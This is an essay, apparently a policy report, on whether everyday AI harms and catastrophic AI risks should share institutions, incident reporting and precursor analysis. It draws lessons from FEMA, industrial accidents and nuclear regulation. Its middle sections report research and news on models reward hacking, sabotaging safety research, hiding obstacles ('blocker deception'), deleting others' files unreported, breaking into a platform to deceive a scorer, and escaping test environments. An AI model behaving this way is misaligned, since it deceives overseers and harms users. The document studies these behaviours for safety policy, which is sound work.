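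Several officials who run FEMA's field operations told the Senate committee that the agency could handle small and medium-sized disasters but was not organised for large ones, even though it had recent practice from the four hurricanes that hit Florida in 2004. The committee's chapter on the agency, *The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA)*, reports that FEMA asked for $100 million for catastrophic planning in the 2004 budget. For 2005, it asked for $20 million to plan housing after a catastrophe and $80 million for its national response teams. The Department of Homeland Security, which had absorbed FEMA in 2003, refused both requests. The national teams had shrunk from between 125 and 175 members to about 25, and the team that went to New Orleans had never trained together.

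The other official inquiries reached similar conclusions. According to Carafano's *The Senate's Katrina Report Draft* (2006), the House, White House and Senate inquiries agreed that the biggest federal shortfall was in preparing for catastrophes. The Senate's recommendations describe catastrophic events as hard to imagine and to plan for adequately (*U.S. Senate Panel Advises Scrapping, Then Rebuilding, FEMA*, Insurance Journal, 2006).

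All this fits the distinct-capacity view, but FEMA may instead have failed because of its position within Homeland Security. Quarantelli himself partly blamed this position, and said that some disaster researchers had predicted the problem for at least three years. Michael Brown, FEMA's director at the time, testified that the department had taken $77.9 million from the agency since 2003, although the department's chief financial officer admitted to only $25 million. In 2004 the department also moved FEMA's preparedness grants to an office focused on terrorism. The director of Alabama's emergency agency complained that he now saw FEMA's staff only when there was a disaster.

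The Senate committee agreed that removing the grants was a mistake, but found "no evidence" that FEMA's place in the department was itself a problem. David Walker, the head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, testified that FEMA's leadership and resources would probably matter more than its place in the department. He pointed out that the Coast Guard belonged to the same department.

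FEMA's earlier history also counts against the rival explanation. The agency was independent in 1992, yet it responded badly to Hurricane Andrew. During both Andrew and Katrina, officials first assumed that the storm had spared heavily populated areas, which delayed help. FEMA improved a great deal later in the 1990s, but the Senate committee wrote on its *Hurricane Katrina* page that its reforms would enable the agency to handle a catastrophe the size of Katrina for the first time. If that is right, FEMA lacked this capacity even in its best years.

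But it is hard to tell from Katrina how much of the failure was due to scale and how much to neglect. Response teams of 25 people with no training budget would have struggled in a much smaller storm. Brown and most of his senior staff had little or no emergency management experience before they joined FEMA. A well-funded FEMA with experienced leaders would surely have done better, though nobody can say whether its response would have been good.

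The committee's remedy is as relevant to AI as its diagnosis. It wanted Congress to abolish FEMA and build a stronger agency within the same department to handle both ordinary disasters and catastrophes. It rejected separate agencies for terrorist attacks and natural disasters because many of the preparations are the same. Despite documenting FEMA's failure in a catastrophe, the committee preferred a joint institution, provided that someone paid for the additional capacity. The distinct-capacity view can be correct about what a catastrophe requires without implying that a separate organisation should provide it.

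### The six differences applied to AI

Quarantelli's list fits some AI catastrophes better than others. Three possible catastrophes are an epidemic that someone starts with a model's help, a cyberattack by AI agents on power grids and hospitals, and a model that its developer can no longer control.

**Buildings.** None of these events has to destroy people's homes or other buildings. But the damage in Quarantelli's examples also reached responders' workplaces, and this could happen with AI. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) describes how a cyberattack could spread through critical systems at the speed of digital communication and shut down health and security services. Even without an attack, an office that uses a commercial AI model to sort complaints would have to stop using it if investigators suspected that the model had caused the crisis.

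**Local officials.** The people closest to an AI failure are usually the developer's engineers. They have the logs, they know how the model was trained, and they can withdraw it. When a chatbot gives dangerous advice, a regulator can ask them to fix it and check the result. If the developer has lost control of the model, its engineers may be locked out of their own systems or unable to trust the logs. Outsiders would then have to lead, as they do after a hurricane, and they would know much less about the model. This is probably the most important of the six differences for AI. An office that handles complaints would get no practice at working without the developer, because the developer can help in all its ordinary cases.

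In a smaller emergency, a company whose AI system fails can normally switch to another supplier, and a regulator can ask colleagues in another country for advice. In a catastrophe, these options may not help, because many suppliers may have built their products on the same model and the other country may have the same emergency. Physical distance also offers less protection against faulty software than it does against floods.

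An attack on electricity or payment systems would interrupt most everyday activities at once, and a severe epidemic would close schools and workplaces. A model that had escaped its developer's control might interrupt nothing at first, so people would go to work as usual, and officials might have trouble persuading them that anything was wrong.

**News media and politics.** Any AI catastrophe would probably attract national news coverage and the attention of ministers. These are poor guides to scale, however, because a frightening AI failure can attract both before it has hurt anyone.

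The list also omits deliberate harm. In 1993 Quarantelli set aside wars, terrorism, sabotage and product tampering because they involve intent to hurt others, and after Katrina he still considered their classification unsettled. Much of catastrophic AI risk involves such intent, whether from a terrorist using a model or from a model working against the people in charge of it.

An event can be catastrophic under the law without being a catastrophe in Quarantelli's sense. The thresholds in California and New York don't depend on the size of the affected community. Suppose an AI agent broke into the controls of a chemical plant and caused a release that killed 60 people. With more than 50 dead, the event would probably meet the legal threshold. But the region's fire brigades and hospitals would still be working, and so would the engineers at the company that built the agent, so in Quarantelli's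 terms it would be a disaster at most.

The claim that demands stay the same across scale is therefore more plausible near the legal threshold than far above it. A joint office would still have to adjust to the differences Quarantelli found between emergencies and disasters, such as working with dozens of unfamiliar organisations, but it could practise that in drills. The claim fails for events that disable the helpers, which are generally the ones people worried about catastrophic AI risk have in mind.

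### Events that have to be prevented

All eight core functions in FEMA's 1996 guide, from warning to mass care, help mainly once an event has begun or is about to begin. They help little if the event cannot be stopped or its damage repaired. Avin and colleagues likewise argue that recovery and compensation are inadequate for technological catastrophes, where people have little time to react and "no second chance".

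Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, offer a way to work out how much this matters. They describe three layers of defence. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to happen at all. Response stops a catastrophe from becoming global. Resilience allows some people to survive a global catastrophe and rebuild. A risk leads to extinction only if it gets through all three layers, so its probability is

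p = c × g × e

where *c* is the probability that the risk causes a catastrophe, *g* the probability that this catastrophe becomes global, and *e* the probability that the global catastrophe kills everyone or prevents recovery. With invented values of 10%, 20% and 5%, the probability of extinction is 0.1%. Halving any of the three values halves the result, so a government should ask which of them it can halve most cheaply.

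Most common functions work on *g*. How useful they are depends on how the damage spreads:

- A large asteroid does global damage at once, so *g* is close to 100% and money for response is mostly wasted. It is better to deflect the asteroid beforehand or to secure food supplies.
- An epidemic grows through many small steps. Officials have many chances to interrupt it, and the earlier they act the more they achieve.
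- A nuclear war can grow from a small trigger to a global catastrophe in very few steps. There are few chances to intervene, although blocking even one step would help a great deal.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe a scenario in which unforeseen rapid learning produces an AI agent that kills humans to stop them interfering with its objectives. They think this would probably escalate in a few large steps, as a nuclear war would. A public warning system would add little if the agent had already gained the means to kill everyone. The chance to stop it would come earlier, when its developer decided how to train and test it and what to let it control.

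Making the model refuse to help could prevent an AI-assisted epidemic, but once the pathogen is spreading, doctors need the same laboratories, isolation rooms and vaccines as in any other epidemic. The argument from prevention is therefore much stronger for some AI catastrophes than for others.

Offices that handle everyday harms also do preventive work, such as testing a hiring tool before employers use it, and everyday harms can be irreversible too, as when a person dies after following a chatbot's advice. But the office can study that death, require a change to the chatbot, and see whether similar deaths become rarer. Officials trying to prevent an event that must never happen cannot improve their methods this way, and have to judge them by tests, drills and lesser failures.

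Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend that a government with a large enough budget invest substantially in all three layers rather than spend everything on prevention, because each layer becomes more expensive to improve as the cheap measures run out. For risks that grow step by step, they advise officials to detect damage early, keep response capabilities running all the time, and make sure that the event cannot disable the response. For example, officials should not store the plan for a power cut on a computer. An office that takes in reports every day is well suited to the first two tasks. Under this framework, everyday harms and catastrophes could share some response capacity, but the most dangerous AI scenarios depend mainly on prevention.

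### Sharing capacity among catastrophes

Rumtin Sepasspour, a policy researcher, takes a position between the shared-capacity argument and the distinct-capacity view. His proposal *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk*, published by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), criticises governments for dealing with one catastrophic risk at a time and missing measures that would reduce several. *A new "all-hazards" approach for reducing multiple catastrophic threats* (Sepasspour, 2023) adds that nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change and advanced technologies share drivers such as geopolitical competition and economic growth. This is again carry-over across type, but among the largest events, so it does not require a catastrophe to resemble an everyday harm.

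Avin and colleagues note that a large asteroid, a volcanic super-eruption and a nuclear war could all fill the atmosphere with dust or smoke and block enough sunlight to ruin harvests for years. A government that had learned to produce food without much sunlight would be better prepared for all three. No government would develop this capacity by responding to ordinary floods, so it is distinct from the capacity to handle everyday emergencies.

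Shared causes are weaker evidence than shared effects that the same institutions should handle two risks. Geopolitical competition may increase the risk from both nuclear weapons and AI, but that does not mean the people who inspect missile silos can test an AI model.

The research organisation RAND examined the same question for the US government after Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring an assessment of global catastrophic risks. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) compare AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. They find that some measures, including civil defence and stronger government capacity, would help against many of these risks and possibly all of them. Others, such as deflecting an asteroid, have little other use. They recommend combining both kinds, with as many measures as possible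 that address several risks, because these reduce the total cost and may help against an unexpected catastrophe.

Their view of scale is closer to Quarantelli's. They think existing planning frameworks can cope with regional, fairly well-understood events, such as a small asteroid impact or a stronger hurricane, but that global or deeply uncertain risks would require new responses and stronger institutions. They add that these could also help with smaller, better-understood events, so preparations may carry over more easily from large events to small ones than the reverse. If the same is true of AI, a government that wants a joint institution should design it around catastrophes first and then give it everyday work. Most proposals for building on existing complaint offices would do the opposite.

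AI fits least well into their comparison. They list response and recovery measures for the other five risks but mark AI "not applicable" because its possible pathways and outcomes are so uncertain. That seems too pessimistic. Elsewhere in the table, they advise keeping the ability to modify or withdraw an AI system after a bad outcome, which would ordinarily count as a response. Uncertainty about the cause is also one of the main reasons to plan around common functions.

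Even among catastrophes, preparing for one only partly helps with another. *No Place to Hide* compares how well different places could withstand seven kinds of global catastrophe, including nuclear war, pandemics and large-scale cyberattacks, and finds none that is resilient to all of them. Australia does best across the scenarios. Isolation, local food production and good government help in many of them, but some helpful factors conflict with one another.

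One practical reason to give catastrophes their own institution is that general hazard planners tend to leave them out. Boyd and Wilson (2025) criticise the New Zealand government's draft briefing on long-term hazards for concentrating on familiar local hazards and excluding global catastrophic risk. Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards with escalation potential*, conclude that existing systems are poorly equipped for global worst cases, and name AI as one of the key factors. A joint AI office could also overlook catastrophes, since they would be much rarer than the complaints it receives every day.

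Sepasspour's approach would group the people who prepare for an AI catastrophe with those who prepare for pandemics and nuclear war, and would leave AI hiring tools to employment lawyers. This makes sense for an epidemic that a model helped start, because health officials would run most of the response whatever the cause. It makes less sense for a model that has escaped its developer's control, because pandemic planners know little about how such a model works. An engineer who has spent years investigating faulty chatbots and hiring tools may know a good deal, if those failures have something in common with the escape.

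## Whether small failures give warning of large ones

The third premise of the shared-capacity argument is that everyday and catastrophic AI failures share causes. Engineers in factories, refineries and nuclear plants have long relied on similar beliefs about small and large accidents, with mixed results.

A precursor is a minor failure or near miss that shares a causal path with a possible major accident. Suppose that, in the same week at an oil refinery, a clerk slips on a wet stair and breaks a wrist, and a relief valve sticks open and releases a cloud of flammable vapour, which the wind disperses. An injury log would record only the broken wrist, but the stuck valve is the precursor. An engineer can identify the other conditions needed for the vapour to kill people, namely a still day and a running engine nearby, whereas no further bad luck would have turned the slip into an explosion.

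To recognise a precursor, people need some idea of how the major accident would happen. Refinery engineers can learn this from past explosions. Nobody has yet investigated an AI catastrophe, so any list of precursors to one rests on experiments and on reasoning about what a more capable system could do.

### Heinrich's ratio

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, made the best-known claim about small and large accidents in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). He estimated that among 330 similar accidents, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety managers later drew the ratio as a triangle and inferred that reducing the less serious accidents would reduce the serious ones in proportion. By that reasoning, halving a factory's accidents from 3,300 a year to 1,650 would cut its expected major injuries from ten to five.

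The inference works when the accidents are similar. A man who slips 330 times on the same oily floor will usually catch himself, sometimes bruise a knee, and perhaps once break a hip. Chance determines how badly he is hurt, so cleaning the floor prevents both the bruises and the broken hip. But managers applied the ratio to whole workplaces, where cuts and slips cause most of the minor injuries while explosions, vehicles and falls from height cause many of the deaths. A firm could prevent every cut finger without making an explosion less likely. The safety engineer Fred Manuele also reported that Heinrich's records have not survived, so the ratio can't be checked.

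Researchers who compared minor and severe accidents have reached different conclusions. Wright and van der Schaaf (2004) sorted the causes of incidents on British railways into 21 types. Only three types differed significantly in proportion among near misses, accidents that caused damage, and accidents that injured or killed people. This is fairly good evidence that minor and severe incidents share causes within one industry. Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998), however, found that in Finnish construction, deaths tended to be more frequent when recorded accidents were fewer. Poor reporting may explain some of this, since a firm that hides its minor accidents may neglect other things too, but a low count of minor accidents still did not indicate safety.

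### The Texas City explosion

On March 23, 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower while restarting a unit. Flammable liquid spilled from an old vent system, the vapour caught fire, and the explosion killed 15 people and injured about 180.

In 2007 the Baker Panel, an independent panel appointed by BP and led by former US Secretary of State James Baker, reported that the company had mistaken falling personal-injury rates for a sign that its refineries had process safety under control. Process safety means keeping dangerous materials inside the equipment meant to hold them. Injury rates almost entirely measure personal safety, which concerns falls, cuts and vehicle accidents and can improve steadily while a refinery's pipes and valves deteriorate.

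The Texas City accident had real precursors. The Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, found eight earlier incidents involving the same vent system between 1994 and 2004. Two were fires, and in the other six the system released vapour near ground level, where a spark could have ignited it. An office looking for warnings would have learned more from those eight incidents than from hundreds of minor injuries such as sprained ankles.

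An AI office that counts complaints could repeat BP's mistake. If complaints about hiring tools fell by half, officials might reasonably conclude that the tools had improved, but the drop would not be evidence that AI agents had become less likely to escape.

### How nuclear regulators select precursors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run its Accident Sequence Precursor programme since 1979, the year of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. That accident had a precursor in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, but the reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and they found the open valve in time. Eighteen months later, almost the same sequence began at Three Mile Island, where a reactor from the same manufacturer was running at nearly full power, and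 about half the core melted. An engineer at the manufacturer had urged the company to warn its customers, but the warning had not reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

Plants have to report certain faults and shutdowns, and the programme's analysts select those that weakened a defence against core damage. They enter each event into a model of that plant, treating whatever failed in reality as failed and giving everything else its usual probability of failing. The model then calculates the probability that the event would have led to core damage. The Commission counts an event as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

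Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant loses its electricity supply and one of its two emergency generators does not start. If the other generator has a 2% chance of failing, and the operators have a 5% chance of not restoring power in time, the probability of core damage is

0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001

which makes the event a significant precursor although nothing was damaged. Had both generators been available, with independent 2% chances of failing, the probability would have been 0.00002, or fifty times lower.

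Nobody could do this calculation for an AI model today, because there is no agreed list of the sequences of events that lead to catastrophe and no record of how often each safeguard fails. But an AI office could select incidents the same way. When an agent gets out of its test environment, investigators can ask, whether or not anyone was hurt, which safeguards failed, which ones remained, and whether those would have stopped a more capable agent that was trying to do damage.

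### Experiments on whether misbehaviour spreads

Cheating and deception could plausibly lead to catastrophe. Training that rewards minor misbehaviour might change how a model behaves in general, and a more capable model with the same tendency might do something disastrous. Experiments can test the first of these steps.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o additional training on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave misaligned answers, such as praise for the idea of AI ruling over humans, about 20% of the time. The original model gave almost none. Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a security class. The apparent intention behind the code therefore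 seems to have mattered more than the flaws.

The eight questions make the effect look more common than it is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original researchers chose them for interesting behaviour, and that the rate was 6% on 48 preregistered questions.

Few companies would deliberately train a model on undisclosed security flaws, so reward hacking is a more realistic starting point. Reward hacking is cheating on a task to pass an automated check, for example by making a program exit before the tests can run. Models learn it in ordinary training because passing the check earns a reward. In an early controlled study, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, examined whether minor cheating could lead to more serious cheating. Its researchers trained a model on a series of increasingly serious tricks, starting with flattery. When they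 then gave it the chance to rewrite the code that calculated its own reward, it did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%.

The effect was much larger in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which Anthropic published in November 2025. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own model training, where those tricks worked. Once the model learned to cheat, it did worse on every test of misalignment. When asked to work on code for research into detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation but not in every task where it acted as an agent.

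The researchers also told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It cheated as much as before, but the wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. This makes it harder to use cheating as a warning sign of wider misalignment, because two models can cheat equally often but behave very differently elsewhere.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both results independently. They trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, and gave it hints about how to cheat. The model became more misaligned only in the runs where it learned to cheat. As in the earlier work, telling the model that cheating was acceptable prevented this.

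But teaching the model the same idea before training failed. The model was first given roughly 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as harmless. Though it then approved of cheating when asked, after training it was more misaligned than a model that had not been given the documents. An office that relied on a model's answers about its own cheating would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

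Cheating can also spread between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Of the agents that saw a cheat labelled as accepted, 94% cheated. When they moved to a new problem with an empty record, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work. Most agents still copied the cheat when it was labelled as rejected. These agents went from cheating to more cheating, though, which is a smaller step than going from cheating to sabotage.

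### How well the results hold up

Later studies agree that narrow misbehaviour can spread but disagree about how often. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the original finding in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open models. Only two became consistently misaligned after training on insecure code. Both had more than 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. In five of the seven runs where misalignment appeared, they could have avoided it by stopping training early, after the model had learned at least 90% of the task.

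Training on reckless medical advice had a wider effect, making all 12 models misaligned. But the researchers measured misalignment with questions about harm and safety, which are close to medical advice, so the effect didn't have to generalize as far.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect sensitive to trivial features of the training data. When a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, the change came largely from a difference in the length of the answers. After the researchers corrected for length, the model could again become misaligned and recover repeatedly.

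Cheating therefore meets the definition of a precursor for some models and some kinds of training. The later part of the path, from general misalignment to mass death, is still a matter of argument, so nobody can quantify how close a cheating model came to causing a catastrophe. Cheating can still be worth studying as a precursor, since nuclear regulators study stuck valves precisely because most of them don't end in a meltdown.

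### Biased decisions

The evidence on bias is more surprising. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models thirteen kinds of harmful training and measured eight behaviours before and after. They expressed each change as a share of how much worse the behaviour could have become. For example, if a model gave discriminatory answers to 10% of questions before training and 28% after, the rise would be 18 percentage points out of a possible 90, for a score of 0.2.

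Discrimination had a correlation of .90 with the average of all eight behaviours, and hostility to humans had a correlation of .89. Answers that could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons had the weakest correlation (.59). Training on insecure code produced no detectable misalignment on Betley's eight questions, but it changed the score on the discrimination test by 0.18.

A sudden increase in bias might thus be a sign that a model's training has gone wrong more generally. The evidence for this is limited, because discrimination is part of the average with which it correlates, and each combination of model and training was run only once. More importantly, if harmful training makes a model both more prejudiced and more hostile, correcting the prejudice will not remove the hostility, because the prejudice did not cause it.

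The biased hiring tool is a different kind of failure, because it would have copied past hiring decisions even if its training had gone exactly as its developers intended. Investigators who find the pattern learn about employers' records. They would learn about other failures only if they also discovered something further, such as a change to an underlying general-purpose model that made many of its answers worse.

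Biased tools and dangerous agents may still share causes inside the company that makes them. A developer that releases products without testing them, or ignores its own engineers' warnings, could cause both kinds of failure. This is plausible, and accident investigators in other industries often find such causes. But because these causes lie in a company's management, an office would find them by comparing companies rather than by studying biased decisions one at a time.

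The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes another path to catastrophe in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. A decisive risk is a sudden event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller harms, including manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations. These harms weaken institutions or people's trust in them, and they reinforce one another. Eventually a shock that a healthy society would have survived, such as a large cyberattack, causes a collapse.

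If Kasirzadeh is right, everyday harms matter greatly for catastrophic risk. But a biased hiring tool would be one contribution among millions, and nobody could tell from a single case how close a society was to collapse. Researchers would have to track trust, inequality and the condition of institutions over many years, which is work more for social scientists than for accident investigators. Her account is also hypothetical, since nobody has shown that biased decisions have pushed a society measurably closer to collapse, or estimated how many it would take.

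### Cheating rates as a warning sign

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. Many readers will draw the inference in the title of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Safety managers drew a very similar inference from Heinrich's triangle.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the cheating rate as the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios with ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

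| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The differences between the top and bottom of the table are far too large to be chance, but small differences mean less. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but according to Faisal its true rate could be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%.

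The cheating rate could work as a warning sign only if it held outside the test that produced it. Existing measurements vary widely. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports three audits of the same set of hacking exercises. One found cheating in 0.3% of all logs, another in 3.4% of successful runs, and Kouremetis's own in 37.1% of successful runs. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, regards its own rates as lower bounds because its program for detecting cheating may miss some cases.

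Cheating would also need to share a cause with the dangerous behaviour. One possible cause is what OpenAI calls reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader rewards and does that instead of what its designers intended. Such a model might delete a colleague's file to finish a task today and disable a monitor for the same reason later. In at least one case, attempts to cheat have already led to a real intrusion: in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face while looking for ways to deceive an automatic scorer. But a model could also cheat because its instructions were vague, and clearer instructions would then stop the cheating without making the model safer in other ways.

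The hardest condition to meet is that lowering the rate must lower the danger. Developers now have a public ranking to improve on, and may train their models to avoid the specific kinds of cheating it counts. In a similar case, Kouremetis added stern warnings to the instructions, and cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% of runs, but the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the systems that ran the test. A nuclear regulator would probably consider the remaining cases more important than the ones the warnings prevented.

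A supervisor who looked only at the cheating rate would have missed a different problem with GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that cheated least. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that in two tests the model failed to mention obstacles to its work, such as a missing file, more often than its predecessor did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this kind of failure in a separate section and calls it "blocker deception".

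Even an accurate rate doesn't measure how much damage each case could do. The technology news site The Decoder reports that AISI warns the consequences could grow as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often. A low rate can also produce many cases when models are widely used, since 0.8% of a million runs is 8,000.

Researchers could test whether cheating is a warning sign by checking whether models that cheat more on ordinary tasks also sabotage, deceive or escape more often in separate tests, and whether training that reduces cheating also reduces those behaviors. Until someone does this across many models, a high cheating rate is a good reason to investigate a model, but a low rate is weak evidence that it is safe.

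### Which failures belong in a shared learning system

Collections of everyday incidents look much like Heinrich's triangle. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, gathers 3,607 unverified reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. An automatic classifier rated 1,468 of them negligible, 1,373 minor, 618 significant and 121 severe. These proportions depend on what people choose to post, and they don't show whether the severe cases had the same causes as the negligible ones.

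In some categories, small and large failures plainly have the same causes. If an agent deletes a folder without permission, the loss is negligible if the owner has a backup and severe if not. The agent's action and the missing restriction are the same in both cases, and the outcome depends on luck, so reports of such failures deserve attention regardless of the damage.

| Everyday failure | Path to a catastrophe | Include it? |
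|---|---|---|
| An agent cheats on a task | Training that rewards cheating can make a model deceptive or destructive in other tasks | Yes |
| An agent hides an error | Supervisors don't find out what it did in time to stop it | Yes |
| An agent deletes files or uses access it should not have | A more capable agent could do far more damage through the same gap | Yes |
| A user talks a chatbot out of its safeguards | The same method might obtain help with a weapon | Yes, the method |
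| A hiring tool repeats past discrimination | None shown for a single case | No, unless it reveals a wider fault in a general-purpose model |
| Criminals clone voices to commit fraud | None shown for a single case | No, unless they defeated a safeguard that other models use |

The evidence differs from row to row. Experiments support the path from cheating to larger failures, at least for some models, while the paths from hidden errors and excessive access rest mainly on engineering judgement. Small and large safeguard failures can share a method of attack. Gray Swan tests whether people can persuade models to help with chemical and biological weapons, and a trick that first appeared in a complaint about dangerous medical advice might work for that too.

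Gray Swan sorts its own tests in a similar way. It puts tests for cheating under "loss of control", one of its catastrophic risks, and tests for bias under "general risks".

Ordinary discrimination and fraud are just as serious if this system leaves them out. Their victims need investigators, compensation and enforcement whether or not their cases help anyone foresee a catastrophe. But only some everyday failures give warning of large ones, mostly those of agents and general-purpose models. Many of these harm nobody, so an office that learned only from complaints would seldom hear of them.

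## One reporting system or two for AI incidents

Officials can learn from an AI failure only if somebody reports it. A job applicant who suspects that hiring software ranked her too low has good reason to complain. Engineers who discover that an AI agent has left its test environment may be the only people who know, and their employer may prefer to keep it quiet. A single reporting system would have to obtain both kinds of report and make good use of each.

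Every incident reporting system has to define what counts as an incident, take in reports, sort them, investigate the important ones and publish what it learns. The work of handling the applicant's complaint and the engineers' report overlaps somewhat at each step, but more at the beginning and end than in the middle.

Reports of everyday harms and of catastrophic risks can use the same terms to record which model was involved, what it did, when, and whom it affected, but they cannot use the same threshold for what counts as an incident. Counting only events that hurt someone would leave out an agent that got past a safeguard without hurting anyone, while counting only safeguard failures would leave out a hiring tool that harmed applicants while working as its developers intended.

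At intake, one website and one list of contacts at developers could serve both kinds of report. But the applicant often doesn't know which company made the software, so she needs a plain-language form without that question. The engineers need a secure channel, because their report may describe a flaw that others could exploit. They probably also need a legal duty to report, since their company gains little from doing so.

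Officials then have to decide which reports to deal with first. The urgency of the hiring tool report depends on how many people the tool has ranked and whether employers still use it. The damage so far is a poor guide to the urgency of the agent report, so officials should ask which safeguards were still working. The two cases have the least in common when they are investigated, because they need different records and experts.

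When a regulator names a faulty hiring tool, other applicants can recognise what happened to them. Publishing details of how an AI agent escaped may help the next attacker, at least until developers fix the flaw. One report could still include annual statistics on both kinds of incident.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and lists seven choices that designers face. They include the policy goal, who sends and receives reports, whether harm must already have happened, whether reporting is compulsory, and whether reporters stay anonymous. A system for bias complaints and a system for escaped agents would probably differ on all five.

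### Existing databases and reporting laws

The broadest collections of AI incident reports are voluntary. The AI Incident Database, which grew out of work Sean McGregor began in 2018, accepts reports of harm or near harm of any kind. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, defines an AI incident almost as broadly, to include injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human or labour rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. A separate term, "AI hazard", covers events that could plausibly have led to such harm. In 2025 the OECD added a common reporting framework, in effect a form with 29 items, seven of them mandatory.

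The OECD's form is good evidence that a shared vocabulary is feasible. But nobody has to fill it in, and both collections rely heavily on information that is already public. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, considers the collections better suited to public accountability than to government use because their scope and reliability are limited. McGregor founded a database that takes in AI incidents of every kind, but in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) he suggests that governments start more narrowly, with reports of AI security incidents.

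The European Union's AI Act mixes the two approaches. Companies that supply high-risk AI systems, which include hiring software, must report serious incidents to a national authority. An incident is serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights. If a hiring tool unlawfully ranks older applicants lower, that seems to count as a serious incident.

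Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must separately report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), developers who sign a voluntary code of practice must report within 2 to 15 days depending on severity, send updates every four weeks, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They must also check news reports, research papers and incident databases for problems with their models, and give users and other companies a way to report problems. A complaint that someone posted to a public database could therefore end up in a developer's report to the AI Office.

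The EU thus uses one broad idea of a serious incident but two reporting channels. So far, only the channel for general-purpose models is in regular use. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

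California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is much narrower. It covers frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
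- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer or user loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The developer must report the incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

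Under this law, a catastrophic risk must cross the threshold for deaths or damage in a single incident and come from one of three causes: a model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a model carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. A voice-cloning fraud with four million victims could cause losses above the $1 billion threshold, but developers probably wouldn't have to report it, because people directed the fraud and it consisted of millions of separate thefts.

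New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has passed a similar law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares both laws with a third.

| System | Who reports | Must someone have been harmed? | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
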